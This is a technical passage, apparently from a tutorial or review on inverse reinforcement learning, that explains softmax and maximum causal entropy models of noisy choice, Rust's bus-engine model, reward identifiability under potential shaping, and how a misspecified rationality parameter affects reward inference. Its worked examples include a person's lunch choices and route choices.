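Without chance events or discounting, the maximum causal entropy model and the trajectory model are the same, so they share the problem of duplicate routes. They differ when chance affects outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared causal entropy with the earlier approach on simulated chases, in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid and their attempted moves could fail. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. Neither model matched how the agents chose, since each agent followed optimal policies for randomly drawn planning horizons.

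The bonus for having several options can greatly change an observer's conclusions. Suppose the noodle shop serves twenty different bowls, each worth 10 to Ana. Her optimal Q-value for the walk is still 6.2, and with β = 2 she would go to the canteen about one day in 31. Under the soft Bellman equation, the open shop is worth about 11.5 and the walk 7.3, so she would go only one day in 260. If she went one day in 31, an observer using soft values would conclude that she likes noodles less, or the canteen more, than she does.

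Without discounting, the bonus can become infinite. According to the 2008 paper, the total weight of all trajectories can fail to converge even if every state has a negative reward. For example, a driver might lose 0.5 on every block and have a choice of two streets at every junction. With β = 1, having two streets adds 0.69 at each junction, more than the 0.5 lost on the block. The combined weight of the possible routes therefore grows with the length of the drive, and the model has no finite solution.

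### What the agent expects of itself

The three models differ in what they assume the agent knows about its own later behaviour. With optimal Q-values, the agent wrongly expects to choose optimally from the next step on. In the trajectory model, at least in a deterministic environment, it chooses the whole plan at once, so it has no later choices to make. With soft Q-values, it correctly predicts how random its later choices will be, but treats that randomness as a benefit.

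This last assumption is odd if the randomness consists of mistakes. In a state with options worth 2 and 0, for example, an agent with β = 1 gets 1.76 on average. The soft value is 2.13, which is more than the 2 a perfect agent would get.

So none of the three models describes someone who foresees their own mistakes and plans around them, for example by avoiding a shop where they tend to overspend. Such a person would value a state at the average Q-value of their noisy choices, with no entropy bonus.

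The derivation from maximum entropy concerns only what an observer should predict, so it does not explain what the randomness means for the agent or why the agent should benefit from it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that their model has the best worst-case accuracy among predictions that use only the past and the average features, where accuracy is the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. This makes the model a cautious way to forecast behaviour.

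### The bus engines of Harold Zurcher

Econometricians had derived the same equations more than twenty years earlier, for an agent that makes no mistakes. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it at an average cost of about $8,000. Waiting saved money but raised the risk of a breakdown. Rust used ten years of records for 104 buses to infer how Zurcher weighed the two.

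Zurcher replaced one engine at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300. If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. Researchers usually dealt with such variation by adding random errors to the predicted choices. Rust called this "internally inconsistent", because Zurcher solves the planning problem perfectly in the theory but departs from the solution at random in the statistical model.

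The same objection applies to softmax on optimal Q-values, which Rawat and Rust contrast with the "internally consistent" soft version. The objection is strong against a theory of perfectly rational agents but weaker against a model of people, who may well overestimate how sensibly they will behave later.

Rust assumed instead that Zurcher saw things that were not in the records, perhaps the sound of an engine. In Rust's model, the reward for each action includes a monthly shock ε(a) that only the agent can see. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

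Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and spread proportional to 1/β. Random utility theory then implies softmax choice probabilities, and the expected value of the largest total of Q(s, a) and its shock is the soft value, (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)). Because the agent cannot foresee next month's shocks, this is what next month's state is worth in advance. Substituting it into the ordinary Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation.

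For this to work, this month's shock must carry no information about next month's once the bus's mileage is known. Rust admitted that this is a strong assumption. A worrying engine noise, for example, would probably still be there a month later.

In this model, the entropy bonus is the average benefit that the agent gets from circumstances the observer cannot see. When the agent takes an action that has probability p, the action's shock is −(1/β) log p on average. At β = 1, this is 0.69 for an action the agent takes half the time and 4.6 for one it takes 1% of the time, because the agent takes an unattractive action only when its shock is large. Averaging over the actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives 1/β times the entropy, which is the bonus.

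### What counts as the agent's welfare

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set the two interpretations side by side: an agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, and an agent that responds optimally to private shocks. Both lead to the same soft Bellman equation and the same probability for every action in every state. An observer who infers a reward function will therefore get the same answer either way. As with single choices, though, the interpretation matters for the agent's welfare.

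The next table uses the earlier example of a state with options worth 2 and 0, at β = 1. It shows the agent's average result when the soft model's randomness comes from mistakes and when it comes from private shocks.

| Who chooses | Mistakes | Private shocks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| A machine that copies the agent's choice frequencies | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| A machine that always takes the option worth 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

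A machine that always takes the option with the higher average value helps only an agent that makes mistakes. If the agent is instead responding to shocks that change what the options are worth, even a machine that copies its choice frequencies does harm. The machine takes the option worth 0 as often as the agent would, but without matching the occasions when shocks make that option better. Removing the option worth 0 has the same effect as always taking the other.

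These differences add up over a sequence. If the agent faces this choice every day and γ is 0.9, every number in the table becomes ten times larger. If the machine that always picks the better option took over, a mistaken agent would gain 2.4 in total, and an agent with private shocks would lose 1.3.

Van der Laan and colleagues define the value of a policy as its expected discounted reward, without the shocks or the entropy bonus. This is the right measure for comparing policies for a machine that cannot observe the shocks, because the shocks average out to zero when its choices don't depend on them. But if an agent responds to the shocks, the measure leaves out part of what the agent gains by choosing for itself.

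An observer cannot tell from records of choices which interpretation is right, so the case for either has to rest on other information about the agent. Rust argued that Zurcher had had plenty of time to learn in more than twenty years of bus maintenance, and had good reason to decide carefully if he valued his job. An observer would have much weaker grounds for assuming that a beginner, or someone distracted on their way to lunch, had a good reason for every surprising choice.

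## What noisy behaviour reveals about the reward

If an observer has the right error model, knows β, γ and the transitions, and can watch the demonstrator indefinitely, they can learn the whole policy, because the frequency of each action in each state converges to its true probability. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separate estimating the policy from inferring a reward function from it. More data help only with the estimation, because even a perfectly known policy is compatible with many reward functions.

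### From odds to Q-values

Taking the logarithm of the softmax odds between two actions gives the difference in their Q-values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/β) log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)]

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. If β is 2 and Ana walks to the noodle shop on 30 days out of every 31, the odds are 30 to one and the difference is ½ log 30, or 1.7. This matches her Q-values of 6.2 and 4.5. The formula holds for softmax on optimal Q-values and for softmax on soft Q-values, as long as the observer reads Q accordingly. Econometricians have used it since Hotz and Miller (1993), who, as van der Laan and colleagues explain, estimated preferences this way without having to solve the agent's planning problem over and over.

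The odds reveal only differences between actions in the same state. By Cao and colleagues' count, this leaves the observer one number short for each state. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to one.

### A reward that always fits

In the maximum causal entropy model, the missing number is the soft value V(s). Rearranging the equations of that model gives

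R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Cao and colleagues proved that whatever number V assigns to each state, exactly one reward function has those numbers as its soft values and produces the observed policy.

The simplest choice is to set every soft value to zero, which leaves R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s). As van der Laan and colleagues point out, the logarithm of the policy is therefore a reward function that fits perfectly. Exponentiating β times this reward gives the choice probabilities, which sum to one in each state. The logarithm of one is zero, so every soft value is zero, as assumed. With no future value to add, the agent applies softmax to the immediate reward and reproduces the policy.

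The table shows this reward for Ana's lunch break with β = 2.

| State | Action | Ana's reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the desk | Go to the canteen | 0 | −1.72 |
| At the desk | Walk to the noodle shop | −1 | −0.02 |
| At the canteen | Eat | 5 | 0 |
| Shop open | Eat | 10 | 0 |
| Shop open | Turn back | 0 | −10 |
| Shop shut | Turn back | 0 | 0 |

Someone with the log-policy reward would behave exactly like Ana but get no pleasure from any meal. They would mildly dislike setting off for the canteen and strongly dislike leaving an open noodle shop without eating.

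The log-policy reward also fits the choices under any discount factor γ, because discounting makes no difference when the future is worth zero, so choices alone cannot reveal γ either. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) credits this result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and notes that identifying γ requires extra restrictions on preferences.

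### Potential shaping

Any two rewards that fit the behaviour differ only by potential shaping. Shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every step. This adds γΦ(s) when the agent enters state s and subtracts Φ(s) when it leaves, one step later. The subtraction is discounted by one more factor of γ, so the two amounts cancel.

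For example, if the canteen has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, going to the canteen earns Ana 4.5 instead of 0, and eating there earns her 0 instead of 5. The Q-value of going there is still 4.5. An observer who sees only her choices cannot tell whether she enjoys the meal or the arrival.

To see that this works in general, suppose that shaping lowers the value of every state s by Φ(s). For an action that leads to state s′, the new Q-value is

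R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = R(s, a) + γV(s′) − Φ(s)

If s′ is random, the same cancellation holds on average. Every Q-value in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), whatever the action. Their maximum and their log-sum-exp fall by the same amount, so the value of the state also falls by Φ(s), as supposed. Since the Bellman equation has only one solution, these values must be that solution. The differences between Q-values stay the same, so the choice probabilities in both softmax models do too.

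Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, at least in a process that never ends, because it is equivalent to giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ). It therefore leaves the agent's choice probabilities unchanged, so an observer cannot learn from someone's choices whether their life is going well or badly overall.

In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged. The converse holds for softmax agents, so two reward functions on states and actions that lead to the same policy must differ by potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar in econometrics and to Cao and colleagues in machine learning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones.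 In these spaces, the observer also learns nothing about situations that the demonstrator has no chance of reaching.

### What the observer can still conclude

A further ambiguity arises if the reward can depend on how a chance event turns out. Ana might get a reward of −1 every time she walks to the noodle shop, because she dislikes walking. Or she might get +1 when she finds the shop open and −9 when she finds it shut, because she likes the walk but hates being disappointed. The shop is open 80% of the time, so the average is −1 in both cases, and only the average affects her Q-values. Skalse and Abate call a change from one of these rewards to the other S′-redistribution, because it redistributes reward over the possible next states (S′) without changing the average.

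Two reward functions produce the same softmax policy exactly when potential shaping and redistribution over next states can turn one into the other, so these two changes account for all of the ambiguity in the reward. This has been proved both for softmax on optimal Q-values and for the maximum causal entropy model.

Redistribution leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged, and shaping lowers every policy's expected reward by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. The observer therefore learns the correct ranking of all policies, including ones that the demonstrator would almost never follow. An error in β does not change the ranking either, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

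Van der Laan and colleagues conclude that an observer can use the log-policy reward in place of the true one to calculate how much better one policy is than another. Suppose Ana always walked to the shop but turned back even when it was open. Under the log-policy reward, this policy is worse than walking and eating by 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.2. Under her true reward, the difference is 6.2 − (−1), which is also 7.2. The observer can therefore compare her options correctly even while being completely wrong about what she enjoys, provided that the environment stays the same.

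### Why graded mistakes are informative

An optimal demonstrator reveals much less about the reward than a noisy one. In a choice between options worth 2, 1 and 0, an optimal agent always picks the first, so the observer never learns which of the other two is better or how much better the first is. A softmax agent sometimes picks the other two as well, and the observer can recover both gaps exactly from the logarithms of the odds. Skalse and Abate proved that optimal behaviour is guaranteed to determine the ranking of policies only when the environment has one state and two actions.

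Optimal behaviour may not reveal every optimal policy. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator always takes the same one, the observer cannot tell that the other is just as good.

Mistakes are informative here because their frequency depends on how much reward they lose. An agent that errs equally often however much reward is at stake reveals only which option is best. A softmax agent with β = 0 chooses at random and reveals nothing. As β grows, serious mistakes become too rare to measure. With β = 2, Ana would turn back from an open noodle shop about once in 485 million visits. By the theorem, an observer with unlimited data could work out from that rate how much she likes noodles, but with any realistic amount of data would learn only that she likes them a lot more than going hungry.

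Mistakes also have to persist for an observer to learn what the worse actions are worth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who are still finding out what is good for them, such as someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers. One of its models assumes only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. But no method can guarantee good estimates of what the other actions are worth. For example, a learner who happens to pick the best action at the start and sticks with it has no regret, and their record looks the same whatever the alternatives are worth.

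In the other model, the learner chooses by softmax on its current reward estimates, which approach the true rewards over time. The observer looks for rewards whose softmax probabilities match the learner's choice frequencies so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this method's average error shrinks to zero in single-state problems if the observer knows the sum of the rewards. For sequences of decisions, they proved a similar result about Q-values, but the rewards must still be recovered from those Q-values. The early, uninformed choices don't distort the estimates in the long run, because later choices eventually outnumber them.

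This result depends on β staying fixed, so the learner must keep making mistakes even after it has nothing left to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that softmax choice with a fixed β models an inability to optimise rather than learning or exploration. The no-regret model may be more accurate for people whose mistakes come mainly from inexperience. If so, an observer can count on learning only what those people eventually choose.

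### When the environment changes

A correct ranking of policies is enough for a machine that works in the same environment as the demonstrator, but a main reason for learning a reward instead of copying behaviour is to use it in a new environment. Suppose the noodle shop closes for good. Ana would now go to the canteen, which is worth 4.5 to her, because the walk to the closed shop is worth −1. An assistant that uses the log-policy reward would still assign −1.72 to the canteen and −0.02 to the walk, so it would send her to the closed shop.

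A smaller example shows what goes wrong. An agent with γ = 0.9 chooses between left and right. Left leads to state X and right to state Y, and the only action in either state leads to the end. All rewards are zero, so the agent goes each way half the time. Adding a potential of 10 at X gives a shaped reward of 9 for going left, −10 for leaving X and 0 for everything else. This reward explains the agent's behaviour perfectly, so an observer might infer it. Then someone swaps the destinations, so that left leads to Y and right to X.

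| | Inferred value of left | Inferred value of right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 | 0 |
| After the swap | 9 + 0 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9 |

The agent still has no preference between left and right, but the inferred reward favours left by 18. With β = 1, the observer would predict that the agent goes left about 66 million times as often as right. The bonus of 9 had offset the later penalty for leaving X, but after the swap the agent can collect the bonus without incurring the penalty.

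The observer could attach the bonus to arriving at X instead of to going left. The bonus would then move with the destination, and the shaped reward would remain harmless after the swap. But going left never led to Y before the swap, so if rewards can depend on the next state, the observer has no evidence about the reward for that transition, and redistribution allows it to be any number.

Skalse and Abate proved that such failures are possible after any change in the transitions, however small. Whatever the demonstrator does, some pair of reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly but rank policies in the new environment in opposite or almost opposite orders. They illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each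 of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both give 1 on average, so behaviour on the slippery grid cannot distinguish them. Once the floor is dry and the robot only moves straight, the first gives 1 for going right and the second gives −1.

A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose a traveller can go to a destination directly or through a stopover. Adding 90 to the reward for going to the stopover and subtracting 100 from the reward for continuing has no net effect when γ = 0.9, but when γ = 0.8 it raises the value of the stopover route by 90 − 80 = 10. Scaling up both adjustments would increase this error, so even a tiny difference in γ can reverse the preferred route. The only exceptions are environments in which actions don't affect the next state.

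These theorems describe the worst case. They show that a badly misleading reward fits the data, but not that a given algorithm would choose it. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would probably infer zeros in the example with X and Y, which is correct. But that answer comes from the algorithm's preference, not from the agent's behaviour. Limiting the candidate rewards removes some of the ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, but this helps only if the true reward is among those left. For instance, if rewards can depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, although shaping is still possible.

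### Fixing the reward of one action

Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in every state, which is often called an anchor action. For example, an analyst may assume that doing nothing brings a reward of zero. If a₀ is the anchor action, the formula for the reward becomes an equation for the missing soft values:

V(s) = R(s, a₀) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

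This gives one equation for each unknown, and the equations have exactly one solution as long as γ is below 1. The analyst then puts V into the formula to get the rewards of all the other actions. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method by fixing the average reward in each state, under any chosen policy, instead of the reward of a single action.

Suppose the observer knows that, for Ana, turning back and setting off for the canteen are both worth 0 and the canteen meal is worth 5. She leaves an open shop hungry once in e²⁰ visits, so the value of being there is ½ × 20 = 10, and the noodles must be worth 10 to her. The value of being at her desk is 4.5 + 1.72 = 6.22, and the reward for walking is −0.02 + 6.22 − 7.2 = −1, which completes the observer's recovery of the table.

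The method recovers the right rewards only if the anchor is correct. If the observer wrongly assumes that the canteen meal is worth 0, the noodles still come out at 10, but the walk comes out at −5.5. The observer explains Ana's occasional trips to the canteen by a strong dislike of walking. This reward fits her behaviour as well as the true one does, so the observer could not detect the mistake from any amount of data on her present lunch breaks. It also ranks her present options correctly. But if she got a longer break and could go on to the canteen whenever the noodle shop was shut, the walk would be worth 0.81 more to her, and the observer would conclude that the change made no difference.

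### Watching in more than one environment

An observer can replace some of these assumptions with more evidence. Cao and colleagues showed that softmax behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator has the same reward function in both cases. Each case has its own unknown soft values, but the formula must give the same reward in both cases for every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives n × k equations for 2n unknowns.

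In the example with X and Y, if the observer also watches the agent after the swap and sees it still going each way half the time, they can rule out the shaped reward, which predicted an overwhelming preference for left. More generally, according to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the ambiguity remains if one set of potentials in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same shaped reward.

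By this test, the swap does not fully determine the reward. The observer could give both X and Y a potential of 10, so that going left or right earns 9 and leaving either state loses 10. This reward fits the agent's behaviour before and after the swap. It fails in a third environment where going right leads straight to the end, because the agent would then earn 9 without losing 10 afterwards.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can easily check. The observer combines the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments into one matrix and calculates its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. This check is less reliable when the observer only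 has estimates of the transitions, because tiny errors can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues derived a separate condition for that case.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition concerns every way of scoring the states that doesn't give them all the same score. For each such scoring, there must be at least one state where the agent's choice of action affects the expected score of the next state. The example with X and Y fails this test, because if X and Y have the same score and the end state has another, no choice changes the next score. Two discount factors would therefore not be enough there. Even where they are enough, the observer needs two demonstrators with exactly the same reward but different discount factors, and must know both discount factors.

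The same test shows whether one softmax demonstrator is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the current state. More generally, Rolland and colleagues found that a reward is easier to identify if the observer knows that it is a weighted sum of a few given features.

Whether a reward is identifiable also depends on how the environment's states are connected. Kim and colleagues studied this in 2021, and Cao and colleagues generalised their results. Suppose a piece on a chessboard moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, for a fixed number of moves. Every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so it visits the same number of black squares whatever route it takes. An observer could add a bonus for black squares to any reward that fits the piece's behaviour, and the new reward would fit equally well. If the piece could also stay where it is, it could collect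 more of the bonus by waiting on black squares, and an observer could tell from its behaviour whether it preferred them.

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. Ana may be much happier on sunny days, but if sunshine affects all her options equally, it doesn't affect her choices. An observer can ignore this when predicting what she will do at lunchtime, but not when trying to learn how happy she is or whether she would like to move somewhere sunnier.

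Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use these ideas to plan what evidence to collect. Their algorithm first selects environments that rule out different sets of rewards, then selects feedback within those environments that takes people little effort to give. With the same budget, the rewards it learned led to better decisions in new environments than rewards learned from evenly spread feedback.

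Larian and colleagues also compared types of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward most when there were five pieces of feedback of each type, but comparisons between two trajectories did better with unlimited feedback. Potential shaping suggests one reason, since it subtracts the potential of the starting state from a complete trajectory's total reward. Someone who compares trajectories with different starting states therefore reveals differences in potential, which choices within a state never do. An observer cannot tell from Ana's choices at her desk whether she likes canteen meals or only likes arriving at the canteen, but she could say whether she would rather begin her lunch break already sitting there.

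### Predictions that don't depend on the ambiguity

Sometimes the observer doesn't need to identify the reward, because every reward that fits gives the same prediction. Econometricians call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues analysed in 2021 when choice data can identify one. The algebra of shaping settles several simple cases:

- If the canteen gives Ana a voucher worth exactly 2 to her, the observer can add 2 to the reward for eating there. All the candidate rewards still differ only by shaping, so they all predict the same new behaviour.
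- If the canteen closes, the observer can delete the action of going there. Shaping still cancels for the actions that remain, so the prediction is again the same.
- If some change doubles the reward for going to the canteen, the candidates disagree. Her true reward for this action is 0, and doubling it has no effect. Under the shaped reward it is 4.5, and doubling it makes the canteen much more attractive.
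- If an action starts to lead somewhere else, the candidates can disagree without limit, as they do after the swap of X and Y.

Van der Laan and colleagues use the second case to estimate, with confidence intervals, how well an agent would do with fewer actions to choose from. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which watching demonstrators in two environments is enough to train an optimal agent for a third, even though the reward remains ambiguous. The leftover ambiguity must make no difference in the third environment.

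When the ambiguity does matter, an observer has to fix the reward by assumption before transferring it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from such an assumption and study how best to use limited data. If an observer estimates the reward in the old environment and then plans with it in the new one, errors in the estimate carry over directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which removes the largest part of this effect. Their experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

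With unlimited data, the two procedures give the same reward, because both select the one that satisfies the assumption. If the assumption is wrong, more data brings them closer to the wrong reward.

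## The temperature parameter

The trade-off between β and the units of value applies to sequences of decisions as well as single choices, because doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, and halving β doubles the entropy bonus to match. Ana's lunch breaks therefore fit β = 1 just as well as β = 2 if noodles are worth 20 to her, a canteen meal 10 and the walk −2. We can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature, 1/β, is meaningless until someone fixes that scale.

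### What a rationality level means

Ana's colleague Ben has the same choice of lunches, and he goes to the canteen 15% of the time, compared with her 3%. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) in favour of noodles are 1.7 for Ben and 3.4 for Ana. Ben may be half as careful as Ana, or he may care half as much about lunch. Watching more lunches won't settle which, so an observer who wants to compare their rationality has to assume something about how much lunch matters to each of them.

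Researchers fix the scale in several ways:

- They set β to 1. Rewards then come out in units of the person's own noise, and carelessness looks the same as a weak preference.
- They use a known amount. If one of the rewards is a sum of money, they can express all the others in dollars, and β measures how reliably the person responds to a difference of one dollar.
- They fix the size of the reward function. When reward is a weighted sum of features, for example, they can require the squares of the weights to add up to one.
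- They choose a prior that makes rewards of a certain size likely. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started with a prior spread of 50 in a moon-landing game and 1 in a driving simulator, roughly matching the size of the rewards in each.

Anchor actions, which econometricians use to remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, do not fix the scale by themselves. An observer may know that setting off for the canteen and turning back are each worth 0 to Ana, and that the canteen meal is worth 5. Then β = 2, with noodles worth 10 and a walk worth −1, explains her behaviour just as well as β = 1, with noodles worth 20 and a walk worth −6.5. One more known reward fixes the scale. If the observer also knows that the walk is worth −1, only β = 2 fits.

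### How much a noisy agent loses

Once the scale is fixed, β limits how much return an agent can lose through noise. For the maximum causal entropy model, Pitis gives the bound

return lost ≤ log n / [β(1 − γ)]

where n is the number of actions and the comparison is with a perfect agent. The bound follows from what the soft agent maximises, which is its return plus 1/β times the entropy of its choices. The perfect agent's policy was available to it and has an entropy of at least zero. The soft agent can therefore have given up no more return than it gained in entropy bonus. That bonus is at most (1/β) log n per step, and discounting makes the sum over all steps at most 1/(1 − γ) times as large.

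For the daily choice between options worth 2 and 0, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 6.9 and the actual loss is 2.4. The bound is loose here because softmax agents rarely make large mistakes and lose little from small ones. With two options and β = 1, the average loss is at most about 0.28 per choice, reached when the options' values differ by about 1.28.

Pitis also shows that, for fixed rewards, the agent's actual return never falls as β rises, so β does measure how well the agent pursues a given reward. But the bound is in units of reward, so it is meaningful only relative to the amounts at stake. If an analyst makes the rewards ten times larger, β becomes ten times smaller and the bound ten times larger.

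### Why the assumed β matters

A wrong β does not change the ranking of policies if the observer has unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward. In practice, observers have limited data and have often fixed the reward's scale through a prior or a list of candidate rewards. The assumed β then determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence.

For example, an observer might know how strongly Ben feels about busy streets, but not whether he likes or dislikes them. Ben dislikes them. The observer watches him choose between a quiet route and a busy one ten times. The first nine times, the quiet route is better for him by 0.2, and he takes it. The tenth time, it is better by 3, but he misses the turning and ends up on the busy route.

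Under the softmax rule, a correct choice between two options whose true rewards differ by d multiplies the odds of the true reward against its negation by exp(βd), and a mistake divides them by the same factor. Starting from even odds, nine correct choices with differences of 0.2 and mistakes with differences totalling 3 give the true reward log-odds of 9 × 0.2β − 3β = −1.2β.

| Assumed β | Probability of the missed turning under the true reward | Odds against the true reward |
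|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 3.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 400 to 1 |

At β = 5, the observer thinks someone who dislikes busy streets would almost never miss such an important turning. They find it more plausible that Ben likes busy streets and made nine small mistakes. Even if the observer had started at ten to one in favour of the truth, they would end up at 40 to one against it. With β = 0.2, they would still be at about eight to one in favour.

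If the observer lets the strength of Ben's feelings vary freely, β no longer matters, because a change in strength can offset any change in β. The best fit is a very faint liking for busy streets, which makes the ten choices only 8% more likely than if Ben had tossed a coin each time. So the choices contain almost no information, and the odds of 400 to one come from assuming a fixed strength of feeling and a high β.

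Assuming too low a β mostly slows the observer's learning. If Ben had chosen correctly all ten times, an observer who assumed β = 0.2 would put the odds at only 2.6 to one in favour of the true reward. After fifty correct choices, the odds would be about 120 to one.

### Overestimating and underestimating β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this asymmetry in theory, in simulations and with people. They proved that if someone mistakenly picks an option worth d less than the best one, the probability of that choice under their true reward is at most exp(−βd). This bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, as the probability of Ben's missed turning does.

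Another claim is that a higher β makes the observer more confident, but the proof covers only the two extremes. At β = 0, a choice carries no information and the observer keeps their prior. As β grows without limit, the observer rules out every reward under which the choice was a mistake. Between these extremes, confidence does not always rise steadily.

Their other theoretical claim is that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward fits best whatever β the observer assumes, so a low β does no harm. The proof has a gap, because it compares only the numerators of the softmax formula. At β = 1, if the chosen option is better by 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 73%. A candidate reward that doubles the difference gives it 88% and therefore fits better. A weaker claim does hold, because the best of n options always has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward.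 A perfect choice can therefore never count against the true reward as heavily as a mistake can.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated a grid in which the colours of the squares determined the reward. An observer weighed 1,000 candidate rewards using five pieces of feedback, which were demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or emergency stops. The researchers measured how much reward a machine would lose by planning with the observer's average estimate. When the feedback was very noisy, assuming β = 1 led to much larger losses than estimating β beforehand, which worked about as well as knowing the true value. Underestimating β did much less harm than overestimating it, so they recommend erring on the low side when no accurate estimate is available.

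Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their own method, which infers a probability distribution over optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from it. They simulated demonstrators with four values of β, from nearly random to optimal, and ran the method on each demonstrator assuming each of the four values in turn. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. The pattern varied with the amount of data, but overall a slight underestimate did better than an overestimate. They scored the method by how much probability it gave to the best action, compared with the demonstrator, so the test is better evidence about predicting behaviour than about recovering rewards.

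A third test is harder to interpret. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops in one Bayesian model, then set the model to overestimate the reliability of some of the feedback. In one condition, the demonstrators had a β of 0.1 but the model assumed 10. The researchers scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to optimal.

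| Feedback used | Grid with a cliff | Grid with sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, β correct | 80 | 95 |
| Demonstrations only, β overestimated | 15 | 10 |
| All four types, β correct | 100 | 100 |
| All four types, β overestimated for demonstrations | 38 | 50 |
| All four types, β overestimated for comparisons | 90 | 90 |

Other kinds of feedback compensated for unreliable comparisons much better than for unreliable demonstrations. But Baur and colleagues created the mismatch by making the simulated people noisier, not by changing the model's assumption. Demonstrations at β = 0.1 contain little information even for an observer who knows how noisy they are. Some of the decline would therefore have happened even with the correct β, and the test doesn't measure how much.

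### Estimating β from known rewards

An observer can estimate β by giving people tasks with rewards the observer already knows. Ghosal and colleagues told their participants which reward to pursue, recorded their choices, and selected the β that made those choices most probable. With this β, the softmax rule predicts the same total reward as the participants earned.

With options worth 2, 1 and 0, for instance, someone who earns 1.58 on average has an estimated β of 1, and someone who earns 1.85 has an estimated β of 2. If a person always picks the best option, β has no finite estimate, because every increase in β improves the fit. A careful person can easily do this in a short test, so the observer needs a prior or an upper limit to keep the estimate finite. Since overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, that limit should not be too high.

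Ghosal and colleagues needed only 20 pieces of feedback in their simulations, five for each of four known rewards. They acknowledge that the method depends on people adopting a reward they are given. It also assumes that β stays the same when people return to their own goals. Someone may take more care over a real journey than over points in a game, in which case the β estimated from the game would be too low.

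A fitted β can also absorb some mistakes that don't follow the softmax rule. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases, in each case with a person who applied softmax with β = 1 to distorted values:

- A myopic person discounted the future too heavily.
- A person with an extremal bias paid too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience.
- An optimist overestimated the probability of good outcomes, and a pessimist that of bad ones.

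Estimating β worked better than assuming β = 1 for myopia and the extremal bias, but not for optimism. Even where it helped, the fitted model often did much worse than an observer who knew the exact bias.

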